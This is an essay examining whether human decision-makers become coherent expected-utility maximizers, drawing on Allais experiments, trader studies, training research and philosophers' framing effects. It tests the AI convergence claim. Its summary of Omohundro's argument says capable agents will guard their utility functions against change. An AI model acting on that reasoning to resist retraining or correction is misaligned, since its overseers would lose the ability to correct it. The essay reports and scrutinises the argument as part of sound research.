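# Whether reflective, intelligent humans converge toward coherent utility maximization

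## What would it mean for people to converge on coherent utility maximization?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. Under the theory, a rational agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Real people often choose otherwise. Some writers on artificial intelligence nonetheless expect advanced AI systems to fit the theory rather well. Their reasoning, called the convergence claim, is that any agent capable enough to examine and change itself will notice that departures from the theory make it lose things it wants, and will get rid of them. Little in this reasoning is specific to machines, and humans are capable agents who reflect on themselves, so evidence about humans is a natural way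 to test it.

### Preferences, gambles and the four axioms

The theory starts from preferences, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats as dispositions to choose: an agent prefers A to B if it would take A when offered the two. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a gamble is then

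EU = Σ p·u

or, in words, the probability of each outcome times its utility, summed over all the outcomes.

Bales's bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, so its average payout is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. But someone whose last £4 is the fare home might assign the loss a utility of −12 and the win a utility of +8. The bet then has an expected utility of −2, and the theory favours declining it. Caution about money therefore does not violate the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a maximizer who values each extra dollar less than the one before will prefer a sure sum to any gamble with the same average payout.

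The formula was long familiar when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it, in the 1940s, from conditions on preferences alone. Later authors tidied the conditions into four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference is more demanding than it sounds. In an example from Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If the person had been indifferent, the dollar would have settled it. What they have is a gap in their preferences, which completeness rules out.
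- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad, or so good, that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed. Someone who prefers $100 to $50, and $50 to a broken arm, will give up a sure $50 for a shot at $100 if the risk to the arm is tiny enough.
- Independence: a part shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them. Whoever prefers A to B should also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is.

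The statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is a version of independence for cases where the probabilities are not given. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate it with a three-horse race. One ticket pays $100 if horse A wins, another pays $100 if horse B wins, and a bettor prefers the first. If both tickets also paid $100 if horse C wins, the bettor should still prefer the first, because the addition is the same for both.

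An agent is coherent if its preferences over outcomes described in advance satisfy these axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, in its modern form, is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

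The axioms constrain how preferences fit together, not what they are for, so a miser and a philanthropist can both be coherent. The theorem shows only that agents who satisfy the axioms choose as if they were maximizing utility. Some philosophers take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient summary of choices, and the theorem is compatible with either view. It also gives no reason to obey the axioms. Thornley points out that it makes no reference to losses or exploitation, so anyone who thinks that agents are worse off for being incoherent needs a separate argument.

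### A money pump

The usual separate argument is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays one cent to switch to pineapple. The diner then accepts a free switch to onion and another back to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one cent less. Because the diner prefers each new slice to the one before, a trader could charge a cent for every switch, and a hundred rounds of three switches would cost the diner $3.

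Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the first slice) does strictly better. The cent can stand for anything the diner values, including the time spent swapping slices. Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would stop the pump, so the argument doesn't show that one is correct. The argument assumes that the diner judges each offer on its own, without looking ahead to where the sequence leads.

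The arguments for the other axioms are more elaborate. Bales finds money pumps in the literature for completeness, transitivity and independence, though Thornley disputes the one for completeness. For continuity, Bales finds only a weaker result. An agent who violates it will pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks, which is strange but doesn't guarantee a loss.

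### The Allais problem

Cyclic preferences seem like a mistake that most people would correct once they noticed it. The best-known violation of independence is harder to dismiss as a mistake. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the example in 1952, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. In the dollar version, a person makes two choices.

In the first choice, option 1A is $1 million for certain, and option 1B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, option 2A is an 11% chance of $1 million and option 2B is a 10% chance of $5 million. Both otherwise pay nothing. Most people choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A, which is known as the Allais pattern.

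No utility function fits both choices. Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because the zero point is arbitrary. Preferring 1A to 1B requires

u(1M) > 0.89·u(1M) + 0.10·u(5M)

and subtracting 0.89·u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1M) > 0.10·u(5M).

Preferring 2B to 2A requires

0.10·u(5M) > 0.11·u(1M),

which is the exact reverse. It makes no difference how cautious the person is, or how little an extra $4 million would mean to them. Someone who badly wants to avoid ending up with nothing can choose 1A and 2A, and someone drawn to the larger prize can choose 1B and 2B. Only the mixed patterns are excluded.

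It is easier to see why independence is the axiom at fault if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles the gambles:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| 1B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 2A | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. Without the column for those tickets, the two choices are identical, so someone who follows the Allais pattern is letting that column affect the decision.

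Allais and Savage disagreed about whether choosing this way is a mistake. Allais thought very prudent people would do it and be right to. Savage's own first reaction had also gone against expected utility theory, but he treated it as an error and corrected it. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais paradox*, documents from the Paris conference on risk, where the problem took shape, that Allais meant it as an argument about the "rational man" and not the "real man". Later economists mostly used it as evidence that expected utility theory describes real people badly.

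Yudkowsky sides with Savage, and tries to show the cost of these preferences with a money pump built on a simplified version of the problem. The agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or gets the option selected by a switch. Position A gives a sure $1 million, and position B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the agent wins the toss, it now prefers the sure $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. If it loses the toss, it has still lost the first penny. In either case, it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

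Some theorists defend the common choices by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who turns down a sure million and ends up with nothing may feel regret, and "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing". Counting the two separately removes the contradiction. But if outcomes can be relabelled after the fact, any behaviour fits some utility function, so the axioms may exclude nothing, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia entry also raises. Outcomes therefore have to be described in advance.

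### The convergence claim, premise by premise

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim its best-known early form. An abstract from 2007, for Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, already has self-improvement driving systems toward an architecture that comes out of von Neumann's economics. The fuller argument is in "The Basic AI Drives", a paper that Omohundro also presented as a talk in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the steps run roughly as follows:

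1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goals, whatever the goals are and however its designers built it.
2. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. A good change pays off for the rest of the system's existence, so the system has strong reason to make such changes, and to study itself and get clear about its goals before it does.
3. An agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own lights. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who goes round in circles.
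4. Market rivals and natural selection put pressure only on the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A system inspecting its own design can consider every possible weakness, and has an incentive to remove them all where doing so is not too expensive.
5. The limit of that process is a rational economic agent, one that maximizes expected utility.
6. Such an agent will protect its utility function, because an agent with different goals would act against the present ones.

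Omohundro allows three exceptions to the last step, but regards them as odd cases. In one, an agent deters others by giving itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, and letting them know about this desire. Omohundro also cites an $8 billion human self-improvement industry as a sign that self-improvement is "in some sense a force of nature".

Yudkowsky's argument is simpler. An agent whose choices cannot be seen as maximizing expected utility is pursuing a dominated strategy somewhere. A sufficiently advanced machine intelligence will not, by default, pursue dominated strategies that humans can spot, so to humans it will look at least approximately like an expected utility maximizer. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but expects humans to be unable to detect the remaining flaws.

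Omohundro describes an agent that finds and repairs its own flaws, whereas Yudkowsky describes how a very capable agent would look to a less capable observer. Yudkowsky's argument applies whether the agent repaired itself or its makers trained the flaws out. Bales reconstructs the core that the two arguments share and gives more weight to training by the makers, because developers will work hard to make their systems competent and an exploitable system is less competent.

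### What the claim leads one to expect of people

Any test on humans has to distinguish being coherent, wanting to be coherent and making oneself coherent. An agent can be coherent without thinking about it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Robert's decisions will fit some consistent price per life, perhaps $500,000, even if he finds it taboo to put a price on a life and reallocates money until he can't save any more lives. Conversely, a person can accept the independence axiom, see that the Allais pattern violates it and want to comply, but still choose the guaranteed million.

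An agent can want to be coherent and still fail to become so. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace for AI Impacts, gives four conditions for an agent to correct an incoherence in its preferences. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which is hard when it lies in a relation among all of its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be big enough to be worth attention. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that a series of good trades must have been good overall. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace concludes that there is a pressure toward coherence, but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

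If competent agents avoid dominated strategies, then people who reason better, or who have trained in probability and decision theory, should violate the axioms less often than others. Humans may fall well short of "sufficiently powerful", and Omohundro's proviso about expense means that many violations could persist where little is at stake. But this trend should still be visible, and clearest where the stakes are high. Allais would have expected otherwise, since he suggested that some people who make the common choices know the probability calculus perfectly well.

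If people converge on coherent utility maximization, they should also correct their violations on reflection. Someone who sees their own violation and understands both the axiom and the case for it has met Grace's first condition. If the argument from losses is as strong as Omohundro and Yudkowsky claim, that person should usually bring their choices closer to the axiom. If they understand all this and keep their original choices, they have made a reflectively endorsed departure. A stable pattern of such departures would count against the claim that people converge in a way that careless violations would not.

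If people converge on coherent utility maximization, those who seriously try to make themselves more consistent should succeed. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because people can't edit their own brains the way a program can edit its code, so the reason for any failure matters. If people want to become more consistent but can't, that shows a limit on human self-control that a machine might not share. If they could become more consistent but don't care to, that counts against the supposed motive for consistency.

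Finally, if Omohundro's sixth step holds for capable agents in general, people should guard their current values. Someone who foresees that an experience will change what they care about should count that against the experience and tend to avoid it, outside a few special cases like the deterrent. A person who takes up a religion or has a child partly in the hope of coming to care about different things is doing roughly what Omohundro expects a rational agent to resist.

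## Do intelligence, training and experience make people's choices more coherent?

On average, people who reason well or handle gambles for a living violate the axioms less than others. But most of the differences are modest, and some disappear or reverse when the experimenter changes the task. Training and experience help most on problems like those people have practised.

### Measuring consistency with budgets

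An Allais problem tests one axiom with two questions. To test consistency more broadly, economists give people many small budgets and look for contradictions among their choices. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) with 1,182 Dutch adults from a nationally representative online panel. Each participant used 25 budgets to buy points in two accounts, and the prices of the points changed from one budget to the next. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. Buying equal points in both therefore guaranteed the same payoff either way, while buying more points in the cheaper account raised both the average payoff and the risk.

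Suppose a participant makes these two choices:

| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a point in X | 1 | 2 |
| Price of a point in Y | 1 | 1 |
| Amount to spend | 80 | 100 |
| Choice | 10 in X, 70 in Y | 30 in X, 40 in Y |
| What the choice from the other budget would have cost | 70 | 90 |

Under budget 1, the participant could have had the 30/40 split for 70 and spent the remaining 10 on extra points, but took 10/70. Under budget 2, the participant could have had 10/70 with 10 to spare, but took 30/40. No fixed ranking fits both choices if the participant prefers more points to fewer. Risk attitude doesn't explain the switch, since a cautious person could take the more even split both times and a bold person could take the less even one both times.

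The efficiency index measures how severe such contradictions are. If all the budgets are cut by the same proportion, the index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, a cut of 10% is just enough, because with less than 90 to spend in budget 2 the participant could not have afforded 10/70. The index is therefore 0.9, which can be read as the participant wasting up to 10% of the budget. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, even across a chain of several budgets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices without such contradictions always fit some utility function.

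That utility function needn't have the expected utility form, so the index tests whether people have a complete and transitive ranking, but not whether they satisfy independence. It also doesn't test whether the ranking is sensible. Someone who puts everything into X every time scores a perfect 1, even though X is often the more expensive account and, when it is, Y would give the same 50% chance of a bigger prize. That person violates dominance, the principle that one should not choose a gamble when another offers at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching some. Only 29 of the Dutch participants put everything into the same account almost every time.

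### Who scores higher?

The average score was 0.881, so a typical participant's budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions in their choices. Choi and colleagues found that less educated participants scored 2.6 percentage points lower than more educated ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. The widest gap was by age, with older participants scoring 5.1 points lower than younger ones. A single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations, but decades of ordinary economic life had not made the older group more consistent than the younger one.

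467 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. (For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Test scores had a correlation of 0.193 with the efficiency index, so they account for under 4% (0.193 squared) of the variation in consistency.

Consistency in the game, which was played for only a few euros, was linked to household wealth. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure. Controlling for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and past income barely changed the estimate. Choi and colleagues conclude that the index reflects a general ability to make good decisions. The link is a correlation, so it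 doesn't establish that inconsistency made anyone poorer.

The education figures also don't establish that schooling makes people consistent, since consistent people may stay in school longer. An earlier group of Berkeley undergraduates and staff had an average consistency score of 0.954 on a harder version of the test with 50 budgets, but Berkeley admits its students partly for their ability to reason.

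### Most of the incoherence is not about independence

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, extended the method to cover independence. Undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA divided 50 budgets among three accounts, each with a one-in-three chance of paying out. The researchers then scored every student's choices against three increasingly strict standards:

| Standard | Share of students scoring above 0.95 |
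|---|---|
| Ordering (a complete and transitive ranking) | 63.1% |
| Ordering and dominance | 28.0% |
| Full expected utility, which adds independence | 16.1% |

All three scores are on the same scale, so we can compare how much each requirement lowers a student's score. Suppose a student scores 0.80 on ordering and dominance and 0.77 on full expected utility. The first score is 0.20 short of perfect, and adding independence lowers it by only 0.03 more. For 85.1% of the students, the shortfall on ordering and dominance was larger than the further drop from adding independence.

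The students' contradictions were also simpler than those of Omohundro's traveller, whose circular preferences conflict only when all three cities are considered together. Dembo and colleagues chose three accounts partly because that design can detect such preferences, but every student who failed the ordering test had directly contradicted themselves on at least one pair of budgets.

This matters for the convergence claim because hardly anyone defends these violations. Independence has had critics since Allais, but few people would argue for paying more to get the same chances. So people could become much more coherent even if the Allais dispute remains unsettled. Two features of the study probably exaggerate the contrast. It counts careless mistakes as violations of ordering and dominance because its analysis accounts for those requirements first. Its three accounts are also equally likely,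 so no choice involves anything like the 1% risk of ending up with nothing that makes the Allais problem so gripping.

### Intelligence helps when the inconsistency is in view

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) ran seven studies in which many of the best-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. Their list, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009), includes anchoring, the sunk-cost effect, framing effects (changes in choice caused only by how the same options are described) and certainty effects that violate expected utility theory. The Allais pattern is a certainty effect of this kind.

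In a further experiment, students with higher ability did avoid some errors more often. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring a draw with 8 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10. Another was probability matching. If a die comes up red 70% of the time, many people guess red on about 70% of the rolls, although they would win more often by guessing red every time. Both problems give participants all the information they need to find the right answer. Both errors also mean accepting a lower chance of the same prize, so they violate dominance.

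The framing and certainty results depend on the experimental design. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version of a problem, and the researcher compares groups. One group might read that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, and the other that 400 of the 600 will die. Nobody has contradicted themselves, and nobody has any hint that another version exists. If everyone sees both versions, an able participant can notice that they are equivalent and answer both the same way. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich therefore limits the claim about framing, anchoring and similar biases to between-subjects designs.

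The between-subjects design resembles ordinary life, in which people usually see only one description of a choice, although one could object that it is unfair to clever people because it gives them no chance to use what they know. Grace's first condition for correcting an incoherence was that the agent can detect it, and these results suggest that higher intelligence does little to help people detect one when they see only one of the descriptions.

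The near-zero correlations also come from university samples, which contain few people of low ability, and a narrow range of ability tends to weaken correlations. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, cite several studies in which broader tests of rational thinking correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Choi and colleagues' figure of 0.193 comes from a broad sample of Dutch adults and is positive but small.

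### Traders, students and the Allais problem

Professional traders should be a good test of the effect of experience, since they weigh risks all day and lose money when they do it badly. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, Haigh and List (2005) gave a small-stakes Allais problem to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and to students. As reproduced in *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*, the first choice was between $7 for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of $7, a 20% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of nothing. The second was between a 25% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $10.

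*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, collects the results of this and 82 other experiments, with 9,152 observations in all. Two of the other studies provide useful comparisons with the traders. Huck and Müller compared students with the Dutch public, and Conlisk gave students the original problem either in the usual form or broken into three steps. In the table, the "reverse pattern" means taking the gamble in the first choice and the smaller, more likely prize in the second, which also violates independence.

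| Participants and problem | Number | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern | Consistent with expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haigh and List: students | 30 | 43.3% | 10.0% | 46.7% |
| Haigh and List: traders | 54 | 13.0% | 16.7% | 70.4% |
| Huck and Müller: public, imaginary millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% | 50.6% |
| Huck and Müller: students, imaginary millions | 70 | 28.6% | 7.1% | 64.3% |
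| Huck and Müller: public, small real prizes | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% | 74.4% |
| Huck and Müller: students, small real prizes | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Conlisk: students, usual form | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% | 49.6% |
| Conlisk: students, three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% | 72.2% |

Someone who answered at random would be consistent half the time, so the 46.7% consistency rate among Haigh and List's students is no better than chance. The traders did much better, though about 30% of them still violated independence. Those traders split about evenly between the two directions (seven people against nine), which looks more like random error than a shared preference for the certain option.

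However, Conlisk's rewording changed students' choices by about as much as the difference between the choices of Haigh and List's students and traders, without any added experience. Across all 83 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that showing the options as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in steps or as frequencies, raises the rate of the Allais pattern by 13.5 percentage points. Once they accounted for the experiments' design, being a student made almost no difference to that rate. Results from a single version of the problem therefore can't establish how coherent a group of people is in general.

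Larger prizes also made the Allais pattern more common, whether the money was real or hypothetical. This counts against the convergence claim, which predicts the fewest violations when the stakes are highest. However, no experiment in the collection offered real prizes above about $1,700, so these data don't show how people would choose with a real $1 million at stake.

### Does the trading floor teach coherence or select for it?

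Haigh and List compared traders with students at a single point in time. The traders may have learned on the job, or people who find such problems easy may be more likely to become traders and stay in the profession. The traders were presumably also older and richer than the students. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time or assign experience at random to separate learning from selection.

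List's work on market experience comes closer to that. At sports-card shows in the early 2000s, List gave people one of two goods of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference to what people wanted, about half should have swapped. Casual collectors mostly kept what they had been given, while about half of the experienced dealers swapped. List later gave randomly chosen participants extra trading experience, and they also became less reluctant to swap, so the dealers' behavior is probably not only because people who swap readily are more likely to become dealers. The effect may be limited to swapping goods. In repeated laboratory markets, the gap between buying and selling prices tends to shrink, but preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, can persist.

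List and Haigh (2005) found a counterexample among traders from the same Chicago exchange. *Do professional traders exhibit myopic loss aversion?* tested whether people bet less on a favourable gamble when they see their results often. This could happen if losses hurt more than equal gains please, because someone who checks an investment every day feels many small losses that someone who checks once a year never notices. The gamble is the same either way, so it is hard to see why an expected utility maximizer would change the bet much. The traders showed this effect more strongly than undergraduates did.

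Traders from one exchange were therefore more coherent than students on one task and less coherent on another. One explanation is that the job teaches habits rather than axioms. A floor trader who cuts back quickly after a loss may stay in business longer, and could carry the habit into an experiment where it serves no purpose. *When the disposition effect proves to be rational* (Guenther and Lordan, 2023) offers some support for this. The disposition effect is a tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost, and it is usually considered a bias. But when prices tend to return to an average, doing this is a good strategy. Among 193 professional traders, the effect ran in the direction consistent with maximizing profit.

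Many people also trade for years without losing the standard biases. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* covers 28.5 million trades by 81,300 members of an online trading community over 28 months. The traders were much more sensitive to losses than to gains, and tended to avoid risk when they were ahead and seek it when they were behind. Trading records are weaker evidence than controlled gambles, because researchers can't see what each trader believed about future prices.

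### Learning from feedback

Van de Kuilen and Wakker studied learning more directly by giving people the same kind of problem repeatedly. Each of their 52 participants worked through 15 pairs of common-ratio choices, like the simplified Allais problem in Yudkowsky's money pump. In each pair, an expected utility maximizer would take either the safe option both times or the risky one both times. Half the participants saw how their gambles turned out, while the other half could only think about their choices.

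The raw choices, which the authors posted as *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)*, show a clear difference:

| Group | Violations in the first five pairs | Violations in the last five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback (26 people) | 47% | 28% |
| Without feedback (26 people) | 63% | 67% |

The groups differed from the start. In the first pair, 12 of the 26 people with feedback violated the theory, compared with 18 of the 26 without. The fall in violations within the feedback group is therefore better evidence than the gap between the groups at the end.

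It is less clear what the feedback group learned. Of its 130 pairs of choices in the first five rounds, 44 were risky both times and 25 were safe both times. In the last five rounds the counts were 63 and 30, so most of the gain in consistency came from people choosing the risky option both times. They may have learned that the risky gamble pays well on average, rather than that a common reduction in the odds shouldn't affect their choice. Either way, their choices moved closer to expected utility, but only the second lesson could be expected to carry over to a different problem. Van de Kuilen and Wakker did not test whether it did.

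Some of the violations without feedback seem to reflect a steady preference rather than confusion. Two participants made the Allais-type choice in all 15 pairs, and a third did so in 14, which people choosing at random would almost never do. Their preference conflicted with independence, and repeating the choices gave them no reason to change it.

In a larger 2025 experiment, with 308 people in Britain and Germany, significantly more participants made choices that fitted expected utility theory in the last 15 of a series of repeated problems than in the first 15. About a fifth did so throughout. Those who learned to maximize utility had higher cognitive ability than those who did not, which suggests that intelligence may affect how fast people learn to be consistent as well as how consistent they are at the start.

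Exposure to a money pump may also make people's choices more coherent. Among the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, Cherry and Shogren tested people on the Allais problem before and after exposure to arbitrage, meaning trades that exploit inconsistent preferences. Consistency rose from 25.9% to 48.1% with real arbitrage, and from 32.8% to 54.1% when the arbitrage was only described. Hearing about the arbitrage apparently helped about as much as losing money to it. However, 42.6% of those who had faced real arbitrage still showed the Allais pattern.

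### Teaching people to choose better

Courses can teach people the principles directly, so they don't have to infer them from results. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) taught students the cost-benefit rules of economics, such as ignoring money already spent that cannot be recovered. The trained students applied the rules more often afterwards, and still did so some weeks later in a seemingly unrelated telephone survey. The survey covered everyday decisions, so the training had transferred beyond textbook problems.

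In 1993 the same researchers reported that economists used such rules more than academics in other fields, and that people who used them tended to have better test scores and higher salaries. These comparisons have the same selection problem as the comparison of traders, since people who already think in terms of costs and benefits may be drawn to economics. The 1990 training study is better evidence that teaching itself has an effect. Stanovich and West found that sunk cost bias was unrelated to intelligence, but the training study shows that such a bias can still respond to instruction, so knowing the rule may matter more than being clever enough to work it out.

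Later training programmes have targeted biases in judgment. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a single session of either a video or a computer game that gave players personal feedback on their errors. The games reduced bias by about 32% immediately and 24% at least two months later, and the videos by about 19% both times. The biases included anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then gave business students a case with no visible connection to the training. Students who had already done the training were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis.

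Curing confirmation bias wouldn't remove the Allais pattern, because the bias distorts what people believe, while the axioms concern how their preferences fit together. Ignoring sunk costs is closer to the axioms, but a person can do it and still violate independence. Of the kinds of training discussed here, only repeated gambles with feedback and exposure to arbitrage have before-and-after measurements of Allais-type choices. In both cases, more than a quarter of the choices still violated expected utility at the end.

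## Are trained experts immune to framing, order and anchoring effects?

Training gives experts little general protection against these effects. Philosophers, judges and estate agents give different answers to the same problem when its wording, its place in a sequence or an irrelevant number changes, often by about as much as people with less training or experience. The clearest exception is a group of senior economists in one small experiment.

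### What the three effects are

The standard example of a framing effect is the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In a later version, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Some participants read that programme A will save 200 of them, while programme B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under A, 600 people will die, and under B there is a 1/4 chance that nobody will die and a 3/4 chance that 800 will. People tend to choose A when they read about lives saved and B when they read about deaths.

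Expected utility theory allows either choice. If u(n) is the utility of n people surviving, A is better when

u(200) > ¼·u(800) + ¾·u(0)

and B is better when the inequality runs the other way. But only the numbers of survivors and their probabilities appear in the formula, so whichever programme is better under one wording is also better under the other. Someone whose preference flips with the wording is also open to a simple money pump. A trader could describe the programmes in terms of lives saved and charge a penny to switch from B to A, then describe them in terms of deaths and charge another penny to switch back.

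An order effect occurs when someone's judgment of a case depends on which cases came before it. The best-studied examples use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. People judge diverting the boxcar more harshly if they have just judged the Push case.

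Anchoring pulls a numerical estimate towards a number the person has just considered. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

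Order and anchoring effects usually show up in judgments rather than in choices between gambles, so they don't directly violate any of the four axioms. But people act on their moral judgments, and estimates supply the probabilities in the expected utility formula. If a wheel spin changes an estimate, it can also change a choice, even though the options and evidence are the same.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

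The order in which philosophers see trolley cases affects how they judge them, even though moral philosophers have argued about these cases for decades. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside academia. Participants rated how good or bad each action was. Among philosophers, 54% rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. For other academics, the figures were 55% and 71%. The difference was slightly larger among the 91 respondents with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics, at 50% and 75%.

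The results were similar for two other kinds of case. One contrasted a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other contrasted snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one. Across all the cases combined, order affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as anyone else's.

This could be learning rather than incoherence, since someone who rates Switch first has not yet thought about Push and might want to change the first rating after reading the second case. But such learning can't explain the answers to a further question, which the researchers asked after participants had seen all the cases. They asked whether it makes a moral difference if one person's death is the means by which several others survive or only a side effect of rescuing them. Philosophers who think that using the death as a means is worse accept the Doctrine of the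 Double Effect, the traditional justification for treating Push as worse than Switch.

By then everyone had the same information, but the order in which they had seen the cases still mattered. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Acceptance was 70% when two pairs of cases both came in the order that encourages people to treat the cases in a pair differently, and 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

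The order of the cases did not affect non-philosophers' views of the doctrine in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect the abstract principle with cases they had read much earlier. If so, philosophers' desire for consistency made the order effect worse in one respect, because they adopted a principle to fit a judgment that was partly due to the order. Their answers agreed with each other, but a different order would have led many of them to equally consistent answers based on the opposite principle.

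### Does reflection or specialist knowledge help?

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to find conditions under which the effects would shrink. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone judged Switch and one other trolley case, either Push or a variant called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops someone into the boxcar's path. They then answered two disaster problems, one about the disease and one about a nuclear meltdown, with one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

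To encourage reflection, the researchers also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond if each case were described differently, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

The table shows the main comparisons between philosophers and other academics. The disaster figures are for the first problem each person saw.

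| Judgment | Presentation | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Switch and Push the same (2012) | Switch first | 54% | 55% |
| | Push first | 73% | 71% |
| Chose the risky programme (2015) | Lives saved | 32% | 43% |
| | Deaths | 79% | 83% |

The wording moved philosophers by 47 percentage points and other academics by 40, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the trolley cases, participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a seven-point scale where 7 is the worst. This was a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. The ratings of Push and Drop moved less, by 0.18 and 0.31. Order again affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and the sample gave at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups.

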